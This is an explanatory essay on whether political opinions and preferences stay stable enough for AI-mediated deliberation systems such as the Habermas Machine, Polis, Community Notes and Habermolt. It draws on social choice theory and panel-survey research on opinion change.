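# Are political preferences stable enough for AI-mediated deliberation and consensus?

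## What does it mean for a political preference to be stable?

AI-mediated deliberation uses AI to help groups discuss political questions and find positions that most members can accept. The software looks for common ground in what participants write or how they vote on one another's statements. Examples include Polis, an online platform for large groups, and the Habermas Machine, the Google DeepMind system at the centre of *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026). Such systems start from the opinions people hold on the day they take part. Opinions can change, and researchers disagree about how much and for how long.

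Suppose five people are discussing whether voting should be compulsory, with three in favour and two against. This is being debated in Britain, where the think tank IPPR proposed fines for non-voters in *Make voting compulsory as first step to new 'democratic citizenship'* (2026), and Klemperer (2026) argues in *Why the National Commission on Electoral Reform must consider compulsory voting* that any national commission on the electoral system should consider it. An AI mediator, a language model that drafts and revises group statements from the participants' own texts, reads the five answers and looks for a statement they can all accept. Now suppose that one of the three supporters, Anna, would say "against" if someone asked her next week, which would leave two in favour and three against. Why her answer would change determines whether the mediator should work from today's answer, ask her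 again, or give her something to read first.

### Opinions, preferences and values

An opinion here means a person's stated position on a political question, usually on a survey scale. A preference is the person's ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective, because they belong to somebody, and comparative, because they weigh one thing against another. Anna's "in favour" is an opinion. Her preference might put compulsory voting without fines first, the present voluntary system second and compulsory voting with fines last, and a yes-or-no question cannot convey that ranking. The gap between opinion and preference can be large. The Western Standard reported that in a Research Co. poll of 814 adults in British Columbia about provincial elections, over 60% agreed that voting should be mandatory, but only 10% wanted financial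 punishment for people who stay at home.

Values are more general. A value, such as personal freedom or political equality, is a standard by which a person judges many different options. In Britain, YouGov found that 71% said people have a duty to vote and 45% supported a law requiring it. At least 26% of respondents therefore believed in the duty without supporting the law.

People's beliefs about consequences connect their values to their preferences. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) illustrates this with a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in northern Australia. One camp put the local community first, thought the road served it, and wanted the road open. A second camp put the environment first, thought the road harmed it, and wanted the road closed. A third also put the environment first, but wanted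 the road open because it believed that tourists on the road would spread concern for the forest. The third camp's belief about tourists therefore led it to the same preference as the first camp, even though it shared its leading value with the second.

A person can therefore change her position on a policy without changing her values. Suppose Anna thinks that compulsory voting might make politicians listen more to young people and renters, as the political scientist Rob Ford predicted in The Independent, or might only add careless ballots. She rates the first outcome at +10, the second at −5 and the present system at 0. If she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the law is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to her, and she supports it. If a discussion lowers her estimate of the good outcome to 30% but leaves her ratings unchanged, the law is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, and she now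 prefers the present system.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that many apparent changes of preference, including those in addiction and fashion, are changes in information, while the underlying preferences stay the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that this explanation can cover every case. Tastes and basic evaluations seem to change too, as most people know from their own lives.

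### Why a survey answer is only evidence

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that most people hold conflicting "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side or the other, on most issues. On this account, a respondent who is asked a question calls some of these considerations to mind, especially those that recent events or earlier questions have made prominent, and bases the answer on them. The paper rejects the simpler view that people already have preferences and survey questions just reveal them.

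Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment that asked Americans whether they would let communist reporters into the United States. In one half of the sample, 37% said yes. Interviewers first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73% of that group were then willing to admit the communist reporters. It is hard to say which figure reflects people's real preference. The second group had just been thinking about fair exchange, while the first group presumably had something else in mind.

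Some respondents do more than report what they think. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (Neblo, Minozzi and Green, 2025) treats an answer as a speech act, an action performed with words. Respondents may cheer for their party, mock a researcher they suspect of bias, or show what kind of person they are. Someone who claims to have voted when she did not may be trying to say that she takes her civic duties seriously. Anna's "in favour" could carry the same message, which would make it weak evidence about which law she wants.

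The ranking itself may also have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that a person can fill in only one way, once she has reflected or learned more, from gaps that she could fill in several ways. If Anna's gap is of the first kind, discussion helps her discover a preference that was in some sense already hers. If it is of the second kind, discussion helps create the preference, and a different discussion might have created a different one. The two cases look the same from outside, so it is hard to tell whether a mediator found a group's view or produced it.

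### Four things that "stable" can mean

The first is consistency, or how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. In January and June 1980, interviewers for the American National Election Studies asked the same people whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. Zaller and Feldman sorted the replies into four categories, including "unsure", and about half of the people landed in the same category both times. Chance would have produced about 30%. About 13% switched from wanting cooperation to wanting a tougher line, or the reverse. Yet the totals barely changed, with about 41% for cooperation in January and 43% in June. Two interviews are not enough to distinguish random wavering from real changes of mind, but Zaller and Feldman point to longer panels in which nearly all of the movement looked random.

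Random wavering is much more likely to overturn a majority in a small group than in a large one. Suppose each of the five people has a one-in-five chance of giving the opposite answer next week, independently of the others. The majority for compulsory voting would then disappear about 35% of the time. In a group of 50,000 people split in the same proportion, support would slip from 60% to about 56%, still a clear majority.

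A change of opinion is persistent if it is still there at a later measurement. After taxes and public spending rose in Britain, NatCen's *British Social Attitudes 43* recorded a turn against both. The share of people wanting taxes and spending cut had never reached 10% before the last three years. This is a lasting shift in the public as a whole, but it is weaker evidence of persistence in individuals. The survey interviews a fresh sample each year, so some people may have returned to their earlier view while others adopted the new one.

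An opinion can also be stable or unstable under different wording. In a 2005 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", and 44% favoured letting doctors "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". The policy is the same, so the seven-point difference comes from the wording. In another of Pew's examples, from January 2003, 68% supported military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. This example is less clear because the longer question mentioned a risk that the shorter one left out, so a person who answers the two differently may still have stable preferences.

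Finally, stability can mean that a person gives the same answer after learning about the issue and discussing it. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a citizens' jury of twelve people who considered five options for a road called the Bloomfield Track. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. At the end, seven wanted to close the road, one of the two extreme options.

A person can have any of these without the others. Someone who has opposed compulsory voting for twenty years without ever hearing a good argument for it is highly consistent, but may still change sides in an afternoon. A respondent who always approves of "the means to end their lives" and always rejects "committing suicide" is perfectly consistent, though her answer depends entirely on the wording. A voter who turns against a tax after seeing her first bill may stay more hostile to it for years, yet give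 answers that vary from month to month around her new position. And a person torn between two considerations may waver as much after a discussion as before it.

These are different problems for the mediator. If Anna is wavering, asking her twice gives a better estimate of where she stands. If she is reacting to a phrase, asking again in the same words repeats the error. If she has not yet heard the case against the law, measuring her current view, however carefully, won't show what she would think after hearing it.

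### Counting preferences and forming them

A group that disagrees can reach a decision by aggregation or deliberation. Aggregation combines people's existing preferences into a collective ranking or choice, as an election does. Deliberation lets people form and revise their preferences by exchanging reasons. If a group is split three to two, aggregation takes that split as given and requires only a fair rule for counting, while deliberation begins a discussion that may change it. Many procedures do both, as when a jury discusses a case and then votes.

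The consensus a mediator looks for also has several meanings. The most demanding is unanimity, where all five people rank the same option first. This is rare in a large and varied society.

A looser meaning is broad acceptance of a statement. People can accept a text that describes nobody's first choice, and Dryzek and Niemeyer note that parties to a mediated dispute often do, because they fear what will happen otherwise. Environmentalists may sign up to "responsible development" when the likely alternative is irresponsible development. In the group of five, the mediator might borrow the "none of the above" option from IPPR's proposal. An opponent who dislikes being made to pick a candidate might accept that, but one who thinks citizens have a right to stay at home would not.

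The least demanding kind of consensus is agreement on what the disagreement is about, which Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus. The parties still disagree about the answer, but they accept that the other side's values are legitimate, that its beliefs are credible, or that a certain set of options is the right one to argue over. A dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado brought together 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a matter of public health, while the Christians saw it as entirely a moral issue. They made progress because they realized that neither side would ever convert the other. In their written agreement, they accepted that prevention methods had to suit communities with a range of moral views. The activists consented to moral education in schools, and the Christians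 to sexually explicit material aimed at gay men, though each side still found the measure it accepted objectionable.

Anna's change of mind would affect each kind of consensus differently. It would break a unanimous verdict and reverse a three-to-two vote. A statement that both supporters and opponents had accepted would have a fair chance of surviving, because people on the side she was joining had already accepted it. An agreement about which values are at stake need not change.

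### Two opposite worries

Consensus-seeking systems are software that looks for statements or options most people can accept. The common objection to them is that they assume preferences exist before the procedure begins and are not changed by it. Logic and rational choice theory also traditionally treated preferences as fixed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic*.

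Part of the objection is that preferences can change over time. Five people who accept a statement about compulsory voting may not have read much about it or met anyone who lives under it, and might have wanted something else if they had. Their uninformed preferences would then be treated as a considered choice. Opinion on this issue has moved. YouGov found Britons in favour by 55% to 37% in April 2015, a month before a general election, but by only 45% to 42% when it asked again. Elections have the same problem, which democracies deal with by holding new ones, but a consensus statement has no expiry date unless someone sets one.

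If people build their answers from whatever is at the top of their minds, then the mediator's question, its summary of the other side, and the order in which it presents its drafts help shape the opinions it is supposed to collect. This part of the objection seems harder to answer, because asking people more often does not remove the mediator's influence.

The opposite worry is that opinions are too rigid for discussion to matter. Many scholars, unlike Zaller and Feldman, think that people have true attitudes that are overwhelmingly stable, and that survey answers fluctuate because these attitudes are hard to fit to vague questions. Zaller later conceded in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that his best-known book had understated the force of opinions that political elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words for an interviewer. When a political position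 rests on faith or party loyalty, exchanging reasons may not change anyone's mind. The mediator would then succeed only by finding language vague enough for both sides to sign, and the disagreement would return as soon as somebody had to write the law.

Both worries can be true of the same person. Anna's answers to a loosely worded question may vary from week to week even though no argument will change her underlying conviction, so unstable answers are poor evidence that she is open to persuasion. Firm values are equally poor evidence that she is closed to it, because she can keep all of them and still change sides on compulsory voting if she changes her mind about what the law would do.

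## Do consensus-seeking systems assume that preferences are fixed?

The idea that a decision procedure can take people's preferences as given comes from economics. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow (1950) asked whether any procedure could turn "known individual tastes" into a consistent ranking of options for a society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Arrow's answer set the agenda for modern social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Several consensus-seeking systems now borrow their methods from that theory.

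Arrow assumes that each person has a definite ordering of every conceivable state of society. His first axiom requires the person to rank x at least as high as y, or y at least as high as x, for any options x and y. His second requires someone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, to rank x at least as high as z. The person makes all these comparisons before learning which options are available. Anna, the wavering supporter of compulsory voting, would already have ranked every possible version of the law, including versions nobody has thought of yet.

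Even preferences as orderly as these can be hard to combine into a group ranking. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. Arrow proved that every method meeting certain natural conditions fails to produce a consistent ranking for some set of preferences.

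The choice of method can also decide the winner. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters. Four rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If only first choices count, a wins. If each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, b wins by nine points to eight.

### Arrow's assumption and Buchanan's reply

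In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), as reproduced by Quotewise, Arrow explicitly assumed that individual values are "taken as data" and that the decision process cannot alter them. He called this the standard view in economic theory, but noted that Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had thought it unrealistic. He added that if the method of choice affects people's values, it becomes much harder to say what makes one method better than another. Suppose a secret ballot leaves Anna in favour of compulsory voting, and a public meeting leaves her against it. Each method may then give her what she wants by the end, and there is no separate preference by which to compare the methods.

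The 1951 assumption excludes only changes in preferences that the method itself causes, so people can still change their minds for other reasons. In his 1950 article, Arrow accepts that when individuals' values change, society's ranking will generally change too. If a news report turns Anna against the law, the method uses her new ranking.

The economist James Buchanan replied in a 1954 article, "Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets", that anyone who defines democracy as government by discussion has to accept that people's values change while they are deciding. Among twentieth-century classical liberals, this definition is most prominent in the work of Buchanan and Frank Knight, according to *James M. Buchanan and Frank H. Knight on democracy* (2020). Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, develops a more radical theme from Buchanan's writings. Economists usually model a choice as solving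 a problem in which the preferences are already known. But if choosing takes time and changes the chooser, preferences emerge along the way, and choice is valuable more for the autonomy it expresses than for satisfying the preferences people started with.

Buchanan's reply does not remove Arrow's difficulty. If discussion changes what people want, anyone who says that a decision satisfies them has to say whether it satisfies the preferences they had before the discussion or after it.

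### Three assumptions in one

Here, a system "assumes" something if its output is right only when that thing is true, even if its designers know that it is often false. For example, election officials who send out postal ballots weeks in advance know that some voters will change their minds before polling day, but they count the ballots as if nobody had changed their mind.

The assumption that preferences are given combines three separate claims. Constancy means preferences do not change during the procedure. Durability means they do not change between the end of the procedure and the use of its result. Independence means the procedure itself does not change them.

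If Anna switches sides halfway through a three-week online consultation because of a newspaper article, constancy fails but independence holds. If she switches after the group has agreed on a statement but before Parliament votes on it, durability fails. If the mediator's draft persuades her to switch, independence fails, and so does either constancy or durability, depending on whether she switches before or after the group agrees.

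Independence is the hardest of the three to secure, because people can't report a preference without some procedure for reporting it. Revel and Pénigaud argue that the decision context shapes preferences and that nobody can capture them objectively. The available alternatives influence what people say they want, as do history, culture and the media. Public and secret votes can give different results, and there are reasons for using either, since secrecy protects voters from coercion and publicity makes them accountable. Revel and Pénigaud see no neutral way to decide which result is the real will of the group. If they are right, no consensus-seeking system can fully satisfy independence, though some interfere with preferences much more than others.

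### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator, consists of two language models. One drafts group statements. The other, a personalized reward model, predicts how much each participant would like each draft. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in Britain with groups of about five people, who spent roughly 15 minutes on each question. The procedure runs as follows:

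1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The drafting model produces many candidate statements from these opinions.
3. The reward model uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the leading candidates to the group.
5. The participants rank these candidates themselves, and the winner goes back to everyone.
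6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The drafting model then writes new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and the earlier winner, and the software and participants repeat the selection.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Both the simulated elections and the real ones use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. If one statement beats every other by a majority, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, as in Arrow's example, the method compares chains of majority wins leading from one statement to another. Each chain is as strong as its weakest win. A statement wins if its strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all of them.

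The process therefore uses preferences at several points. The prediction in step 3 assumes that they stay fixed, but only for a few minutes. If reading the drafts changes Anna's mind, the ranking she gives in step 5 records her new view. By then, however, the software has discarded most of the candidate drafts based on her earlier text, possibly including one that would suit her new position. She can use the critique to ask for it back.

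Tessler and colleagues tested whether the critiques made a difference by having 245 people write critiques and then rank revised statements, some of which the machine had written without them. People ranked statements higher when the machine had used the critiques, so the critiques evidently added useful information that was missing from the first opinions. The experiment cannot show whether people had initially left things out, were reminded of a forgotten reason by a draft, or changed their minds after reading it.

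Tessler and colleagues allowed for the possibility that discussion would change people's views. They surveyed participants' positions before and after the discussion and asked whether their views had moved. On average, groups ended up closer together. The procedure ends with that survey, so it doesn't measure whether participants still endorse what they agreed a month later. Yet Tessler and colleagues suggest that the common ground a group finds could inform later proposals, which would require it to last.

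Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine is built on a narrow model of democracy in which people form their preferences outside deliberation. He says the software only maximizes the group's existing preferences, while deliberative democracy should give people room to reflect on what their preferences ought to be. Participants write and rank alone, so they never have to defend a position to someone who rejects it. He adds that the machine needs an agreement to work, whereas Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after, held that a deliberation can end without one and that every outcome must stay open to challenge.

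Some of this criticism goes too far. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that the designers report changes of position, which he attributes to the machine's proposed agreements rather than to argument between equals. But a procedure that changes people's positions plays a part in forming their preferences. He could more accurately object that it leaves out mutual justification. His charge that the machine is utilitarian rests on a 2022 prototype, which picked the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. The 2024 version counts rankings instead.

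His point about the machine's goal is stronger. Its designers trained it to win endorsement, so a statement that five people like scores equally well whether they are well or badly informed. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it does no fact-checking. When they used it for a virtual citizens' assembly, they left out the usual expert testimony. Participants could change their minds, but they had little besides the machine's statements to base a change on.

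### Polis

Polis, which Colin Megill launched in 2014, uses votes instead of essays. Organizers in Taiwan used it to gather public input on rules for Uber. Participants submit short comments on a topic, and others vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each one. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. Most cells are empty because few people vote on every comment.

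The software then simplifies the table. A person who has voted on 200 comments has 200 numbers in it, but people who agree with one comment tend to agree with certain others. A statistical technique called principal component analysis uses these patterns to find the few dimensions that account for most of the differences between people. Each person becomes a point on a map, and a clustering algorithm groups the points that lie close together.

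Finally, the software looks for comments that people in every cluster accept. One way to score a comment is to multiply its approval rates across clusters. Suppose one cluster has 40 people and another has 20. If 32 people in the large cluster and 12 in the small one agree with a comment, its approval rates are 80% and 60%, and its score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If 39 and 5 agree with another comment, its rates are 97.5% and 25%, and its score is about 0.24. Both comments have 44 supporters out of 60, but the first scores higher because its support is more even across the two clusters.

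Polis collects preferences vote by vote, often at different times. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) compare how several deliberation systems handle revision and note that new votes and comments in Polis accumulate. Polis has no step for asking early voters to vote again, so it assumes that preferences stay the same for as long as the consultation lasts.

Random wavering matters little in a large consultation, but a real shift of opinion can distort the result. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a comment in the first week and 60% agree. A scandal then changes opinion, and 40% of another 1,000 voters agree in the fourth week. The table shows 50% support, which matches neither week. The shift can also distort the clusters. Two people who would agree on everything if they voted today may land in different clusters because one of them voted before the scandal.

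Polis also shows people what others think, which could change their own opinions. Its developers want participants to see how their opinions compare with everyone else's. Revel and Pénigaud call the process "minimally reflective", since people react to one short comment after another. A comment that Anna reads on her last visit may make her regret her first ten votes, but those votes remain in the table.

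### Bridging-based ranking in Community Notes

Bridging-based ranking means ranking items by their approval among people who usually disagree. Polis does this with clusters. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, does it with an equation. Users write notes on posts and rate whether other users' notes are helpful. For each user u and note n, the software predicts the rating v:

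vᵤₙ = m + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- m is a constant that reflects how favourable ratings are overall.
- iᵤ is the user's general generosity, since some people rate almost everything as helpful.
- iₙ is the note's own helpfulness, once the other terms have accounted for who rated it.
- fᵤ is the user's position on a scale of viewpoints, and fₙ is the note's position on the same scale. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

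The software uses matrix factorization to search for the values that best reproduce the ratings it has, then uses those values to estimate the missing ratings. It has no labels for which side each user is on. It selects notes with a high iₙ.

Suppose m is 0.4 and two users with average generosity (iᵤ = 0) have viewpoints of +1 and −1. A partisan note has iₙ = 0.1 and fₙ = 0.4, so its predicted ratings are 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9 from the user on its side and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1 from the other. A neutral note has iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0, so its predicted rating is 0.7 from both users. If nine out of ten raters were on the partisan note's side, its average rating would be 0.82, higher than the neutral note's 0.7. The software still ranks the neutral note higher because it compares the notes' iₙ values, which are 0.3 for the neutral note and 0.1 for the partisan one.

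Designers can apply the same mathematics to policy statements, although rating a fact-checking note is not the same as preferring one policy to another. The equation gives each user a single viewpoint, fᵤ, for all her ratings, whenever she made them. If Anna has spent two years rating notes from one side and then changes her politics, her old ratings still place her on the side she left. When she approves of a note from her new side, the calculation counts this as approval from the opposing side. New ratings will gradually correct her position, but until they do, many people changing sides in the same direction could make a partisan statement appear to have support from both sides.

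Revel and Pénigaud, crediting two colleagues, add that the fitting procedure seems to push users towards opposite ends of the viewpoint scale even when the ratings are not polarized. If so, the equation may overstate how firmly people belong to a side as well as how long they stay there.

Their example of bridging on Remesh, a platform that the United Nations uses in peacebuilding, also shows how weak the resulting consensus can be. A statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of loses to one that 30% and 35% approve of, because the rule ranks statements by the lower of the two figures. Most people in both parties do not approve of the winning statement. Like Community Notes, Remesh predicts the votes people have not cast, with a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%. These predictions rely on people continuing to vote as their past votes suggest.

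### Generative social choice

Looking for one statement that everybody can accept may hide real disagreement. In 2023, Fish and colleagues proposed generative social choice, a method that produces a short list of statements to represent different parts of a group. Revel and Pénigaud describe a trial with 100 people.

The method gives each person i a utility function, uᵢ(s), which is the rating that person would give to any statement s. People can't rate every possible statement, so the method uses a language model to answer two kinds of query. For the first, the model estimates uᵢ(s) from person i's survey answers and a few ratings they have already given. For the second, the model takes a group of people and a number r, and tries to write a new statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

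If five statements are to represent 100 people, each should represent 20, so r is 20. If 19 people rate a statement 10 out of 10 and everyone else rates it zero, its twentieth-highest rating is zero. A statement that 25 people rate at 7 has a twentieth-highest rating of 7, so the method selects it instead. The software then sets aside the 20 people who like this statement most and repeats the process with the remaining 80, until it has five statements.

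Fish and colleagues proved that, if the queries return correct answers, this procedure represents every sufficiently large group with shared views. If 20 people all rate their assigned statements below a given level, there is no other statement that all 20 would rate at or above that level. According to Revel and Pénigaud, no other method of this kind yet offers such a guarantee.

The guarantee holds for one set of utility functions. If 11 of the 20 people assigned to a statement later turn against it, the software still counts all 20 as represented. It has already set all 20 aside, so the 11 people's new view does not influence any later statements. Participants in the trial did rate the results, but their ratings were used to test the method and were not a step in it.

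The utility function also requires, as Arrow did, that people have a ranking of everything, because it includes a value for every statement anyone could write, even those no one has read. If people put their answers together from whatever comes to mind, as Zaller and Feldman argue, Anna may have no rating for a statement until she reads it, but the model assigns one anyway. Revel and Pénigaud say that both generative social choice and the Habermas Machine assume "dynamic opinion formation". That fits the Habermas Machine, where people can revise what they wrote. In generative social choice, the statements are open-ended, but people's answers don't change.

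### Digital representatives

A digital representative speaks or votes for a person in her absence, so it has to rely on what she said earlier. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write participants' critiques of a draft statement, one step in a procedure like the Habermas Machine's. They used 1,662 discussions involving 2,290 people in Britain. The models received the question, a participant's opinion and the draft, and learned to produce the critique that the participant had written. The researchers then tested the models on people and questions that were not in the training data.

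They define a good representative as one that leads the mediator to an outcome worth as much to the participants as the one they would have reached themselves. It does not have to copy a person's words. Each participant i has a "type", θᵢ, which captures her preferences over outcomes, and a payoff that depends on the outcome and on θᵢ. When trained representatives replaced one or all of the critiques, the payoffs hardly fell. But a model calculated those payoffs, and the participants were not asked about them.

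The type θᵢ stays the same throughout a discussion, so constancy is part of the definition of a good representative. The training data may still contain changes of mind, since people wrote their critiques after reading a draft. A model could therefore learn how people with a given opinion typically react to a given kind of draft. It couldn't learn whether Anna would be an exception, and the procedure has no step at which she could correct it. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulations, in which researchers test decision procedures before using them with real people. They do not recommend letting the representatives replace people in actual decisions.

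The experiment also gives reason to doubt that one person's change of mind would have much effect. Replacing a single critique made little difference to the revised statement, and the researchers observed that the mediator tends to disregard critiques unlike the others. This seems to conflict with Tessler and colleagues, who found that minority opinions had a weight of 36% in revised statements when minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. Both results can be true, because a minority in a group of five may have two members who raise the same point, while a person who has just changed her mind may be the only one to raise hers.

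Habermolt, a platform built by Low and colleagues, makes representatives available to the public. A representative interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file called a memory. At intervals the user sets, it checks the open deliberations, joins those for which it judges the memory sufficient, and uses the memory to write an opinion. It also ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The platform then applies the Schulze method to the rankings to pick the winning statement.

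Habermolt does not assume that preferences are constant or durable, at least in its design. It has no rounds and no fixed closing date. When someone adds a candidate statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the representatives rank it. Users can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or the statement at any time, and each edit triggers a new count.

Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through a representative hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. This is poor evidence that the other 83 had stable opinions. Most were absent when their representatives took part, and although a weekly email points out one recent action for review, they may not have read it or cared enough to respond. When users don't check what their representatives do, the system still relies on their opinions staying the same.

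When a user makes an edit, Low and colleagues cannot tell whether she is correcting her representative's mistake or has changed her mind. An edit to the representative's memory affects only its future contributions. If Anna turns against compulsory voting after her representative has argued for it in six deliberations, she has to find and change its contributions to all six herself.

Some of the opinions may not have been the users' own. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were (1 means identical in meaning). Opinions that representatives wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those based on a fresh interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, but it suggests that the language model fell back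 on its own habits when it lacked knowledge of the user. If such an opinion stayed the same for years, that would not show how stable the user's views are.

### Which designs assume what

| Design | When preferences enter | Does anyone ask again? | What fails if preferences move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Written opinions, then rankings and critiques | Yes, during the session, but not afterwards | The group may no longer endorse its statement when someone uses it |
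| Polis | Votes on comments, cast at different times | No, new votes join the old ones | Totals and clusters mix earlier and later opinions |
| Community Notes | Ratings of notes | Only through ratings of other notes | A change of side can pass for agreement between sides |
| Generative social choice | Survey answers and sample ratings | Not as part of the method | People count as represented by statements they now reject |
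| Jarrett and colleagues' representatives | A written opinion | No | The critique defends a position the person has left |
| Habermolt | An interview and a stored memory | Users can edit at any time, but few do | The representative keeps stating the old opinion |

The objection that consensus-seeking systems treat preferences as fixed therefore applies only to some designs. Polis, Community Notes and generative social choice rely on preferences staying the same, because they combine answers without rechecking them. The Habermas Machine relies on this for only a few minutes at a time, and its designers expected opinions to change and measured the changes.

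Revel and Pénigaud would openly invite people to change their preferences. They propose "AI reflectors", in which a language model prompts people to reconsider their first thoughts and offers contrary facts and other people's experiences before it summarizes what the group thinks. This would deliberately give up independence. They acknowledge the risk that the model will interfere with people's thinking or that people will rely on it too much.

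Designers can also make a system less vulnerable to changes in preference by collecting more than a ranking. *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (Kato, Owa and colleagues, 2025) describes software that records which options participants could live with as well as which they prefer. It then proposes an option everybody finds acceptable, a compromise, or a new alternative. If Anna changes which of two versions of the law she prefers but could live with either, an agreement on one of them still holds.

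How long preferences need to stay stable depends less on the software than on how people use its output. A statement that helps a group see where it currently stands only needs to be accurate at the time. A government that wrote the same statement into law would be relying on the participants to hold that view for as long as the law was in force. Revel and Pénigaud would limit AI-generated judgements to roughly the first use, as guides to discussion that people can keep questioning, and they oppose using them to make binding decisions.

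The length of time also differs greatly between designs. In the Habermas Machine, a person makes her final choice about 15 minutes after giving her first opinion. A Habermolt representative may join a deliberation months after the interview its memory came from, and the person it represents may not know it has joined.

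## Do political opinions last when nobody is trying to change them?

Some uses of consensus-seeking systems depend on opinions lasting for months or years. The best evidence on whether they do comes from panel surveys, in which interviewers ask the same people the same questions every few months or years. Nobody sets out to persuade the people in a panel, who follow the news, change jobs and argue with their relatives as usual between interviews.

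Many people answer differently when asked the same political question a second time, and researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about why. The respondents might have no opinion and be guessing, have an opinion that doesn't fit the question, be torn between two sides, or have changed their minds.

### Guessing

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, argued that many respondents were guessing. He used a panel of American voters interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between answers two years apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would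 mean that the first answer did not help predict the second.

Opinions on school desegregation were among the more stable, while opinions on foreign aid were less stable. The least stable answers were about whether the government or private business should provide housing and electric power. Party loyalty was far more stable than any policy opinion, which Converse found ironic because parties are supposed to exist to pursue policies.

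Two facts counted against the explanation that respondents were simply changing their minds. First, the total for each answer hardly changed, so changes of mind in one direction would have had to match those in the other almost exactly. Second, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If each change of mind had built on the last, the correlation should have weakened over time. For example, a correlation of 0.4 between successive interviews two years apart would have fallen to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 over four years.

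Converse therefore proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and always give it, and everyone else answers at random. If 13 in 20 people repeat their first answer, then six have an opinion and 14 are guessing, seven of whom repeat themselves by luck. Anyone who switches sides between the first two interviews must be guessing, so about half of them should switch back in the third. The answers about housing and power fitted the model almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The other questions fitted less well, so he allowed for a small "third force" of people who had genuinely changed their minds.

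He concluded that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians have fought over for years, and that researchers should not count anyone without beliefs on an issue as part of the public for that issue. He thought the people without opinions differed from issue to issue, so someone who knew nothing about foreign aid might still care about race.

Smith collects other signs that people invent answers. In a survey in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 14% and 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question gave an opinion on it anyway. In a 1978 experiment, interviewers asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who answered "don't know" was 4.7% when the interviewers did not mention that option and 22.4% when they did. Consensus-seeking systems also differ in whether they offer a way to decline.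 Polis users can press "pass", while Habermas Machine participants are all asked to write at least ten words.

### Vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the survey questions instead. Suppose Anna firmly supports compulsory voting with a small fine, but only if people can choose "none of the above". Asked whether "voting should be compulsory", she may tick "agree" this year, thinking of the fine, and "not sure" next year, thinking of the missing option, without having changed her mind. Achen estimated that this kind of measurement error accounted for nearly all the changes in answers in Converse's panel. He also pointed out that Converse had to revise the questions before putting them to members of Congress, because the simple wording made them hard to answer.

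Converse had partly anticipated this reply. He found that people who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the standard questions on it, almost as steady as party loyalty. The wording of those questions was apparently clear enough for people who cared about the issue.

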